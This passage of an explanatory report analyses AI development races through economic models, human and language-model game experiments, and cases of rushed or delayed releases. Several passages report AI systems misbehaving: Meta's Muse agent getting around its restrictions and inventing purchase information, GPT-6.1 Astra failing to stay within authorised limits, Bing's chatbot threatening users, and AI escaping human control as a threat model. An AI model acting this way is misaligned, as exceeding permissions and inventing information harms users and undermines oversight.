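If both teams know both capabilities, A chooses a safety level of only 30%. Suppose A chose 50%, for a score of 1.3. B could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 20%, and it would do so because a nearly one-in-five chance of success is better than the 0 it gets if A succeeds. A therefore lowers its safety to 30%, which is its lead over B divided by e. At that level, B could catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would be worth nothing to B. A strong leader with a close rival is thus far less careful when it knows the rival's capability.

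The table gives the average chance of disaster at µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but more information and more teams don't always raise it. When cutting corners gives a large advantage and enmity is moderate (two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5), the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, with teams that know only their own capability, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in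 that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now publish test scores with most releases, which brings them closer to full knowledge of each other's capabilities, although they can still hide their strongest internal models.

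This doesn't make secrecy a good policy. As Armstrong and colleagues admit, secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and rivals who agree to stop need some way to see that the others have stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, hidden capabilities also make a slow pace harder to sustain. The two models differ on secrecy partly because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to one another afterwards, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms adjust their speed as they go, so a firm that can see its rival speeding up can respond.

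### Racing at a loss

In Armstrong's model, each new team brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead assume that the industry's firms divide a fixed pool of resources, such as chips and researchers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks.) Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. When more firms share the pool, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed and less into safety.

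A small example, made for this text and much simpler than their model, shows the mechanism. N firms have equal budgets. Each puts a share x into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of coming first is its part of the industry's total spending on speed, and the firm that comes first keeps a prize worth 1 with probability 1 − x. If a firm spends the share y while each of its rivals spends x, it expects

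y / (y + (N − 1)x) × (1 − y)

Raising y improves the firm's chance of coming first but reduces its chance of keeping the prize. The best choice of y is where these two effects cancel. Since the firms are identical, we look for a best choice that matches what the others choose. This gives (N − 1)(1 − x) = Nx, so x = (N − 1)/(2N − 1).

With two firms, each puts a third of its budget into speed, and the chance of disaster is 33%. A firm whose rival does this expects to gain 0.33 of the prize's value by doing the same, and only 0.30 by spending either a fifth or a half on speed. If both agreed to spend 10%, each would expect 0.45, but either could break the agreement by spending 23% and expect 0.54, leaving the other with 0.27. With five firms the risk of disaster is 44%, and it approaches 50% as the number of firms grows. Most of the increase in risk comes with the first competitor, because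 a firm with no rivals could put almost everything into safety and still be almost certain of the prize.

In this example, a disaster harms only the winner, which loses its prize. If a disaster also inflicts a loss of 1 on every firm, including those that lost the race, the equilibrium share becomes (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

| Firms | Risk if a disaster costs only the prize | Each firm expects | Risk if it also costs every firm 1 | Each firm expects |
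| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33% | 0.33 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.20 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 43% | 0.14 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.11 | 29% | −0.14 |

The shared loss makes every firm more careful. Yet once there are four firms, each expects to lose from the race and none leaves. If one dropped out, the other three would keep racing with a 25% chance of disaster, so the firm that left would expect a payoff of −0.25 instead of −0.09. All four would prefer that nobody built the system, which would give each a payoff of 0.

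Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold in their own model, which they call a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above it they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda explained to the news service of her public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm might as well compete and hope to win.

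This would explain why some executives warn about advanced AI while spending billions to build it, and why they ask for regulation that would bind them too. But the model shows only that people who sincerely fear AI could act this way. An executive who expected to profit and wanted what Sacks calls regulatory capture would behave much the same.

The model also complicates proposals to limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses when the market passes the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because firms spend part of them on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The authors also see merit in a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed, since it could make private firms more cautious.

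### How large the effect might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race among AI companies, covering the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability.

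| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **One rule for all labs** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Two racing labs** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three racing labs** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four racing labs** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until three labs chose to spend 50%. The row for three labs is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it, so these figures are not forecasts. He also finds that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, competition for the prize explains less of the extra risk, though still a large part.

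Gan's exercise is most useful for explaining why labs race. Gan asks how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Labs under a common rule would accept a month's delay if it lowered the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab would require a reduction of 8.3 points. Half a point of the difference arises because each of three labs counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 points arise because a lab that arrives later is less likely to win the market.

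The two causes also reinforce each other, and neither alone would produce a race at the original speed. If speed no longer helped a lab win, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If speed still helped but each lab bore the full danger of its own research, the chance would fall to 33%.

Requiring more safety work reduces risk much less when labs are still free to race. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety work rises from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, whereas the same amount of safety work combined with a common rule on speed would bring it to about 4%. Feeling safer gives labs room to move faster, and competition gives them a reason to do so.

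Gan also considers a case in which every lab publishes its findings about capability immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and labs would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. This is compatible with Armstrong's warning that learning how close a rival is gives a lab a reason to hurry, because that reason disappears once the lab has everything its rival has. In practice, openness would have a much weaker effect, because labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign competitors who would read whatever they published.

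The models disagree about how much a third competitor matters. Adding one to a race between two raises the risk from 33% to 40% in the budget example and from 53% to 75% in Gan's calculation. In Armstrong's model, with µ = 2, e = 1 and teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, it raises the risk from zero to 33%. The results differ partly because the Chicago model gives a new firm a share of an existing pool, while Gan gives it its own computing power. Gan also tries a version in which each extra lab adds its own danger to the total. Each lab may then slow down as the number of labs grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculated. A regulator could reasonably conclude that mergers between developers tend to reduce racing, but could not work out from these models how many developers would be safe.

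### What people do in a race

All these models assume that firms calculate their best move. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Matching choices paid the amounts given earlier (2 each for unsafe, 1 each for safe). When the choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so players could expect about nine rounds.

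Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it. But a winner could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players who finished behind did not face this risk. In total, 340 people completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

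The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as people facing 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate set of gambles, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then added the group facing 10%, which differed modestly from the other two (by about a third of a standard deviation). The regressions and the discussion indicate that this group took more risks, as one would expect, but one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

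The clearest of the other patterns Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people copied their opponents. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that means the chance of an unsafe choice goes from 50% to about 70%.

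The evidence for the finding in the title, that people who fall behind take more risks, is weaker. In the fullest analysis, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to do so again. Averaged over all situations, the data show no tendency for players who were behind to take more risks. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that unsafe choices provoke unsafe choices, but only slight evidence that being behind leads to them.

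### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game, with the same steps of 1.0 and 1.5 and the same expected length of nine rounds. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 54% for its GPT-5.4-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for Google's Gemini models.

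People varied widely, while each model mostly repeated a few patterns. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's races fit the most cautious of four types of play found among the human players, a type that included only 39% of the humans. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but behaved differently. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of people's choices, but it did not stand out as a predictor of the model's.

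The effect of falling behind depended on the wording of the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that laggards take more risks. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, and the model chose unsafe development 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

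It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models may well do better. Still, these results are a good reason not to interpret a model's cautious choices as a considered preference for safety, or its unsafe ones as recklessness.

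Small-stakes games like these can test whether a proposed mechanism affects anyone at all. The human experiment shows that people with no grudge against their opponents and no unusual taste for risk will match a rival's unsafe choices even when this may lose them the prize, so a race doesn't require reckless executives.

The games can't show how large the effect would be in a company. Players risked a small payment and decided alone in a few minutes, while a company has a board, lawyers and staff who may refuse to go along. A company also stands to lose much more, which could make it either more careful or more determined to win. The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, but an AI accident may also hurt customers and strangers. Every player had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behavior came from competition. Players also saw each other's choices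 after every round. Companies can see when a rival releases a product, but usually not how much testing it skipped, so the copying seen in the experiment may be weaker in the industry, or may follow rumors instead of facts.

### Whether customers and reputation reward safety

All of these models and games leave out the possible benefits of a reputation for caution, which could reverse the result. A company known for caution may win customers who prefer safe products, attract staff and embarrass its rivals into copying it. People in the industry, particularly at Anthropic, call this a "race to the top". In Armstrong's model, customers who punished carelessness would have much the same effect as a higher µ, because cutting corners would give a team less of an advantage. With two teams, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 50% to zero. A race to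 the top is therefore plausible in principle, but it depends on how much real customers reward safety.

There is some evidence that competition can also reward safety. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic both having models that behaved in untrustworthy ways neither company wanted. Once one of them found a fix, the other would come under pressure to find one quickly. Rivals have also adopted similar safety policies. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* notes that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks share structural features with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable.

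None of this is strong evidence for the larger claim. A few days of downloads show that some customers like a company that takes a public stand, not that they would pay more or wait longer for a model that has gone through extra months of testing. Users could notice the untrustworthy behavior for themselves. Dubach points out that large labs facing the same regulatory pressures might have developed similar policies without copying Anthropic. He also expects rivals to have less reason to copy a company as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts.

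*Don't rely on a race to the top* mainly objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer is safe enough. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. In a race where the winner's precautions decide the outcome, one developer that lags on safety but is capable enough to win can undo the care taken by all the others.

Reputation also did not keep Anthropic from abandoning its best-known commitment. Its earlier policy required it to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be confident that the model would be safe. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were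 "blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The argument that a careful team should try to win has some force. In Armstrong's model, a careful team that loses protects nobody, because only the winner's safety counts. But a team can also lower its safety to stay ahead, and each time it does, there is less reason to prefer its victory to anyone else's. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sees similar weakening at Google, OpenAI and xAI. She blames a system in which companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance, rather than careless individuals.

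Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, puts more of the responsibility on the companies. He told Axios in March that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), by September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was writing that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue their developers' intended aims) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If customers already rewarded caution enough, OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to slow down before then.

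Customers probably reward the kinds of safety they can see. A chatbot that flatters its users or invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, and the first company to fix the problem may gain from it. But customers can't see a small chance of disaster, and strangers would bear most of the harm, so competition may well make AI products more pleasant and reliable while making their development more dangerous.

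A company could still slow down first and hope that others follow. In the Chicago model this can work, since rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps if it loses. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times what a losing lab keeps, and with four, more than eight times. Below those levels, rivals speed up, because the first lab's restraint makes pulling ahead more rewarding for them. Even when rivals slow down, they do so only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

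## When firms release a system before it is ready

The models in the previous section treat caution as effort spent during development. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, instead assume the system is already built and study when firms release it. They find that competition can lead rival firms to release earlier than is best for them jointly, or to wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's accidents.

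### One firm without rivals

The model has two periods. A firm's system is unsafe with probability λ. If it is safe, it earns the firm a profit B in each period it is on the market and gives customers a further benefit C. If it is unsafe, it causes harm D, and the firm is liable for part of that harm, L. The firm then withdraws the system, so the harm happens only once.

The firm can release in the first period and find out from experience whether the system is safe, or it can spend that period testing. Tests never flag a safe system, but they detect an unsafe one only with probability β. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that the system is unsafe without eliminating it. If that chance starts at 30% and β is 80%, it falls to about 8%.

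Suppose both periods count equally. A firm that releases at once gains an extra period of profit if the system is safe. It loses L in the cases where testing would have caught the fault. As long as tests catch more than half of all faults, it does better to release at once if

(1 − λ)B > λβL

If tests catch less than half, waiting for them is never worthwhile. The calculation for society has the same form, with the whole benefit B + C in place of the profit and the whole harm D in place of the liability. The two calculations agree for every value of λ and β only if D/L = (B + C)/B, which is the same as

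(D − L)/L = C/B

For a firm's incentives to match society's, the harm it does not pay for, divided by its liability, must equal its customers' benefit divided by its profit. Suppose the harm is 100, the firm's liability is 20, the customers' benefit is 40 and the firm's profit is 10. The uncovered harm is 80, or 4 times the liability, and the customers' benefit is 4 times the profit, so the incentives match. If tests catch 80% of faults, the firm and society both favor immediate release only when the chance that the system is unsafe is below about 38%.

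If a court or legislature cuts the liability to 10, uncovered harm rises to 9 times the liability. The firm then releases at once if the chance that the system is unsafe is no more than 56%, which is too early when that chance is above 38%. Making the firm pay for all the harm would make it too cautious. It would test any system with more than an 11% chance of being unsafe, because it would bear the whole loss and collect only a fifth of the benefit.

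A law can set the right liability and still fail if the firm cannot pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this the judgment-proof problem, and compares the possible damage from an AI disaster with the cost of COVID-19 to the United States, which one estimate puts at $16 trillion. For a harm that large, with the same ratio of customer benefit to profit, the right liability would be $3.2 trillion, about 39 times what Anthropic raised from investors in November. A firm that could pay only a fraction of that would behave as if the law had set its liability too low.

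### Two firms and the advantage of going first

Now suppose a rival also has a system. If both firms are on the market, they split the profit, and each pays half of what a lone firm would owe for an unsafe system. If only one firm releases in the first period and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other firm enters. The two systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, because developers use similar methods and build many products on a few underlying models. Everyone learns whether a released system was safe, but test results stay private.

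Choi and colleagues give several reasons why the first firm might keep its lead. Users' questions and corrections supply data that improve the model and attract more users. A company with a better model can use it to write code for the next one. Customers who switch lose an assistant that has learned their habits. Training costs rise so quickly that a market of a given size supports fewer and fewer firms. These advantages are uncertain, though. Choi and colleagues cite the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that the data advantage may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if more data soon stops improving the model.

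The size of the lead determines what kind of game the firms are in. Suppose a safe system earns 100 per period for a firm alone on the market, and an unsafe one costs it 100. Both systems have a 55% chance of being unsafe together and a 45% chance of being safe together, and tests catch every fault.

If both firms wait, each has a 45% chance of earning 50 in the second period, an expected payoff of 22.5. If both release, each has a 45% chance of earning 50 twice and a 55% chance of losing 50, an expected payoff of 17.5. The other payoffs depend on the market share that the first firm keeps.

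| A firm's expected payoff | First firm keeps 90% | First firm keeps 70% | First firm keeps 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both wait** | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| **Both release** | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| **It releases, its rival waits** | 30.5 | 21.5 | 17 |
| **It waits, its rival releases** | 4.5 | 13.5 | 18 |

At 90%, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, so both release early even though their joint profit would be highest if neither did. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. At 60%, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so no race occurs.

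At 70%, a firm prefers to wait if its rival waits (22.5 against 21.5) and to release if its rival releases (17.5 against 13.5). Both firms waiting and both firms releasing are equilibria, so this is an assurance game. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this case to the fear of missing out. In this example, waiting is a firm's better choice only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will wait.

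The fear arises partly because a firm that follows its rival into the market shares the losses. A firm that releases alone risks losing 100, while one that releases alongside its rival risks losing 50. If each firm bore the full loss of 100 whatever its market share, two firms that released together would each expect to lose 10, and in all three columns a firm whose rival had released would prefer to wait. Assuming a split loss is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of customers, such as leaked bank details, but less reasonable for a fault that would let one criminal cause a disaster with either firm's system.

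Similar systems make a race more likely. If the two firms' faults were independent, the chance that both systems are safe would fall from 45% to about 20%. The first firm would then face a competitor less often in the second period and would gain less from going first. In the 90% column, early release would become one of two equilibria instead of the only one.

### When each firm waits for the other

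Tests are perfect in that example, so a firm has nothing to learn from watching its rival. Suppose instead that tests catch 80% of faults, the chance that both systems are unsafe is 60%, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. The systems still share the same fault or have none, so a firm can learn whether its own system is safe from its rival's release.

If both firms release, each expects 10. If both wait, each expects 9.2, because tests sometimes miss faults. If only one releases, it expects 4, while the firm that waits expects 16 because it joins the market only if its rival's system proves safe. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and expect 9.2 instead of 10. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, except that releasing is now the cooperative choice, because each firm wants the other to find out whether the system is safe.

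Choi and colleagues map these outcomes by setting liability equal to one period's profit and weighting both periods equally. With those settings, both firms gain by releasing at once if the chance that a system is unsafe is below 50%, so the paper looks only at systems above that level. As the chance rises, the market moves from races to the bottom, to too little entry, to no distortion. The boundaries below come from the paper's formulas.

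| Share the first firm keeps | Race to the bottom | Too little entry | No distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **60%** | 50% to 55% | 55% to 73% | above 73% |
| **75%** | 50% to 60% | 60% to 73% | above 73% |
| **90%** | 50% to 64% | 64% to 73% | above 73% |

In the last column, with 80% danger, two firms that both released immediately would each expect to lose 20, so no firm would release untested even if it could coordinate with its rival.

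The other two columns show where a distortion can occur for some combinations of testing quality and similarity between the systems, though not necessarily all. The map assumes that when there are two equilibria, the firms settle on the one that both prefer. Without that assumption, races driven by the fear of missing out can occur over a much wider area, including parts of the middle column.

Probabilities above 50% follow from the low liability, though they may seem unrealistic for any product a company would consider selling. If an unsafe system cost a firm nine times a period's profit, releasing it untested would lose money on average once the chance that it was unsafe exceeded 10%, although Choi and colleagues do not map the three outcomes for that case.

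### The firms' interests and the public's

"Too little" entry here means too little to maximize the firms' joint profit, and it may not be too little for the public. In the example where both firms wait, releasing immediately would raise the chance of harm from about 22% to 60% and give a 40% chance of having a safe system one period sooner. The public is better off waiting if the harm is more than about 1.04 times the combined benefit to the firms and their customers in one period. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that when both periods are weighted equally and the harm is large enough, the public always does best if neither firm releases early.

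With two firms, the liability condition aligns only their joint interest with the public's, so each can still gain by releasing first. A higher liability can stop a race by itself, and in the 90% column raising it from 100 to 150 would be enough. But the higher penalty might also hold back systems that would benefit the public, and some firms could not pay it.

Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the advantage of going first, for example by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They would also give academic researchers more computing power, so that developers' methods become less alike. Where these measures are not enough, they favor direct rules based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act. The proposal for open-weight models conflicts with their assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and end the harm, because a developer cannot recall copies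 that others have already downloaded.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Early release does not prove that a firm is racing, because a firm without rivals would also skip testing if the expected profit were high enough. Proving it would require showing that the firm would have waited longer if its rivals had been slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists losing customers to less cautious competitors as a drawback of delay, but it is harder to establish whether a firm released a particular system early for that reason.

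Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, to a first group of users on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and a day after Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. Within days, the Bing chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love to a New York Times reporter. On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge at the launch that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. In April the New York Times reported that Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, had argued in an internal email that it would be a fatal error to worry about problems the company could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a new kind of product would win in the long run. At least some executives, then, believed that moving first brought a large advantage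 and treated this as a reason to hurry.

We can only infer that Microsoft would otherwise have found the faults before release. The company said that a product this new could improve only through public use, which matches the model's idea of release as an experiment. A belief that going first will bring an advantage is enough for a race, even if the belief is wrong. In this case the advantage proved small. By the end of 2023, Bing's share of searches had risen by less than one percentage point, according to StatCounter figures reported by Bloomberg.

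### Shortened tests at OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. It presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In September the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives had wanted to launch before Google. If the sources are right, OpenAI set its deadline around Google's event. The reports do not show that longer testing would have changed the decision to release.

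The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers now had days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed pressure to release quickly and keep a competitive edge, while OpenAI credited automated tests and more efficient procedures. Both explanations could be true, and shorter tests are not necessarily worse. The report supports the claim that competition in general played a role, but it does not link any specific cut in testing to a specific competitor. That month OpenAI also revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

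Competition may shorten tests for catastrophic risks more than other tests, because guarding against rare catastrophes wins a firm few customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the same point and cites a growing number of reports that leading firms are rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta's Muse is a personal agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel for a user. The company held it back in April 2026 to make it more secure, then released it in the United States on 8 September. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reports that Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, said the extra work had allowed it to reach the minimum bar for release. Employees were still reporting serious faults that week. In one test, an agent got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private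 photos.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the company's delay in launching Muse as evidence that companies can be careful without an agreement. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he wrote that Meta had delayed for several months without asking its rivals to do so first. He argued that companies have an incentive to be careful because people will not use agents that disobey them and because developers face significant liability for harm. Both can be true, but they may still not be enough, because the incentive from liability depends on how much of the harm a company expects to pay for.

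The delay shows that a large competitor sometimes waits, but not that Muse was ready. BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes employees receiving messages about bank balances that were not theirs and orders they had never placed. Some feared that the agent was mixing up people's accounts, but Muse was also inventing information about purchases, so the messages do not prove a leak. By then people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times.

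No public evidence shows that a rival's schedule prompted Meta to release in September. Somewhat more evidence suggests that Meta's release influenced a rival. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, writes that Muse's rise to the top of Apple's App Store compelled OpenAI to unveil a competing product, Dots. OpenAI announced Dots about three weeks after Muse appeared, which is probably too little time to build such a product from scratch, so Muse may have sped up the announcement more than the development. "Compelled" is Forlini's interpretation, and she quotes no one at OpenAI to support it.

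### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. Two days later it began a restricted release, starting with selected organizations, with access for paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limits the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

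In Choi and colleagues' model, firms must release to everybody or to nobody. A staged release lets a firm learn from real use and start winning customers while exposing fewer people, so it reduces both the harm from releasing early and the benefit of waiting. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the day OpenAI announced Astra's classification, but the dates are the only evidence that the two launches were moves against each other. OpenAI has publicly attributed Astra's staged release to the model's ability to assist cyberattacks.

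OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the plan because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. Two weeks later Meta released new models that Zuckerberg said had reached the frontier, so OpenAI was holding back while a rival caught up. Waiting may have hurt OpenAI less than it would hurt a company with nothing to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, but OpenAI has not given that as a reason for the delay.

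The decision fits the model, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI was racing. In the model, a failed test proves that a system is unsafe, and even a firm in a race to the bottom would not release a system it knew was unsafe. Competition affects whether a firm runs the test before release and how long it gives its staff to find a fault.

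## Why rivals who would all rather stop keep going

A company that shelves one model can stay in the race by training the next. Leaving the race is harder, even for executives who say they would like everyone to slow down. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." On a panel with Hassabis, Amodei said he expected AI to match people at almost everything in a year or two, and wished the world had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. When the moderator remarked that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them.

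The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these remarks as a sign that neither company wants to slow down alone, though each would like to do so together with its rivals. The paper attributes the words "I would prefer that" to Amodei, but the World Economic Forum's transcript attributes them to Hassabis. Speech-recognition software produced that transcript, so it may contain errors. Amodei's doubt also concerned rival states. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to its adversaries, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that even two companies might fail to do so.

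### How far two firms go when each can see the other

In the model, two firms start with equally advanced technology and develop at full speed until they choose to stop. A firm that stops cannot start again, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While at least one firm is developing, a disaster may strike that ends both firms' profits forever, and the risk depends only on the most advanced system. Fudenberg and Koh's examples are an AI that improves itself out of human control and one that helps somebody build a deadly pathogen. Developing the technology creates this risk but using it does not, so the risk ends once both firms stop, and both keep earning from what they have built. If only one stops, the risk continues and that firm's profits shrink as its rival advances.

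A firm that develops for one more month raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. If its rival's technology stayed where it was, the firm should continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the risk. Fudenberg and Koh apply this rule to two imaginary firms. The first, which they call a monopolist, has a rival that never left the starting point. The second is level with its rival and believes the rival will advance no further. This belief is too optimistic, so a firm that would stop even while holding it has no good reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the more advanced firm always stops somewhere between the points where these two imaginary firms would.

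Suppose the firms split a market of fixed size according to a logit formula. A firm that has developed for *x* years, against a rival that has developed for *y* years, gets the share

e^x / (e^x + e^y)

A one-year lead then gives a firm 73% of the market, and a two-year lead 88%. With this formula, a firm's profit grows as it develops at a rate equal to the share of the market it does not yet have. Suppose the disaster rate is 0.1 times the level of the leading system, or 10% a year at level 1 and 50% a year at level 5.

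When two firms are level, each lacks half the market, so the upper bound is where 0.5 = 0.1*t*, or *t* = 5. If the rival is still at zero, the firm lacks 1/(e^t + 1) of the market, and the lower bound is where this equals 0.1*t*, at about *t* = 1.63. ("Monopolist" is a loose term here, since the stalled rival began with half the customers.) The chance of a disaster on the way is about 12% if development stops at the lower bound and 71% if it stops at the upper bound.

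The firms never go past 5 because either of them can end the race there. If one stops, the other sees it immediately and stops too, because going on alone would raise its profit by at most 0.5 a year, and by less as it pulled ahead, while the disaster rate would be 0.5 and rising. Past 5, the firms are in an assurance game, and being able to see each other is enough to solve it. Before 5, a firm whose rival stopped would carry on for a while, because it would win customers faster than it added danger.

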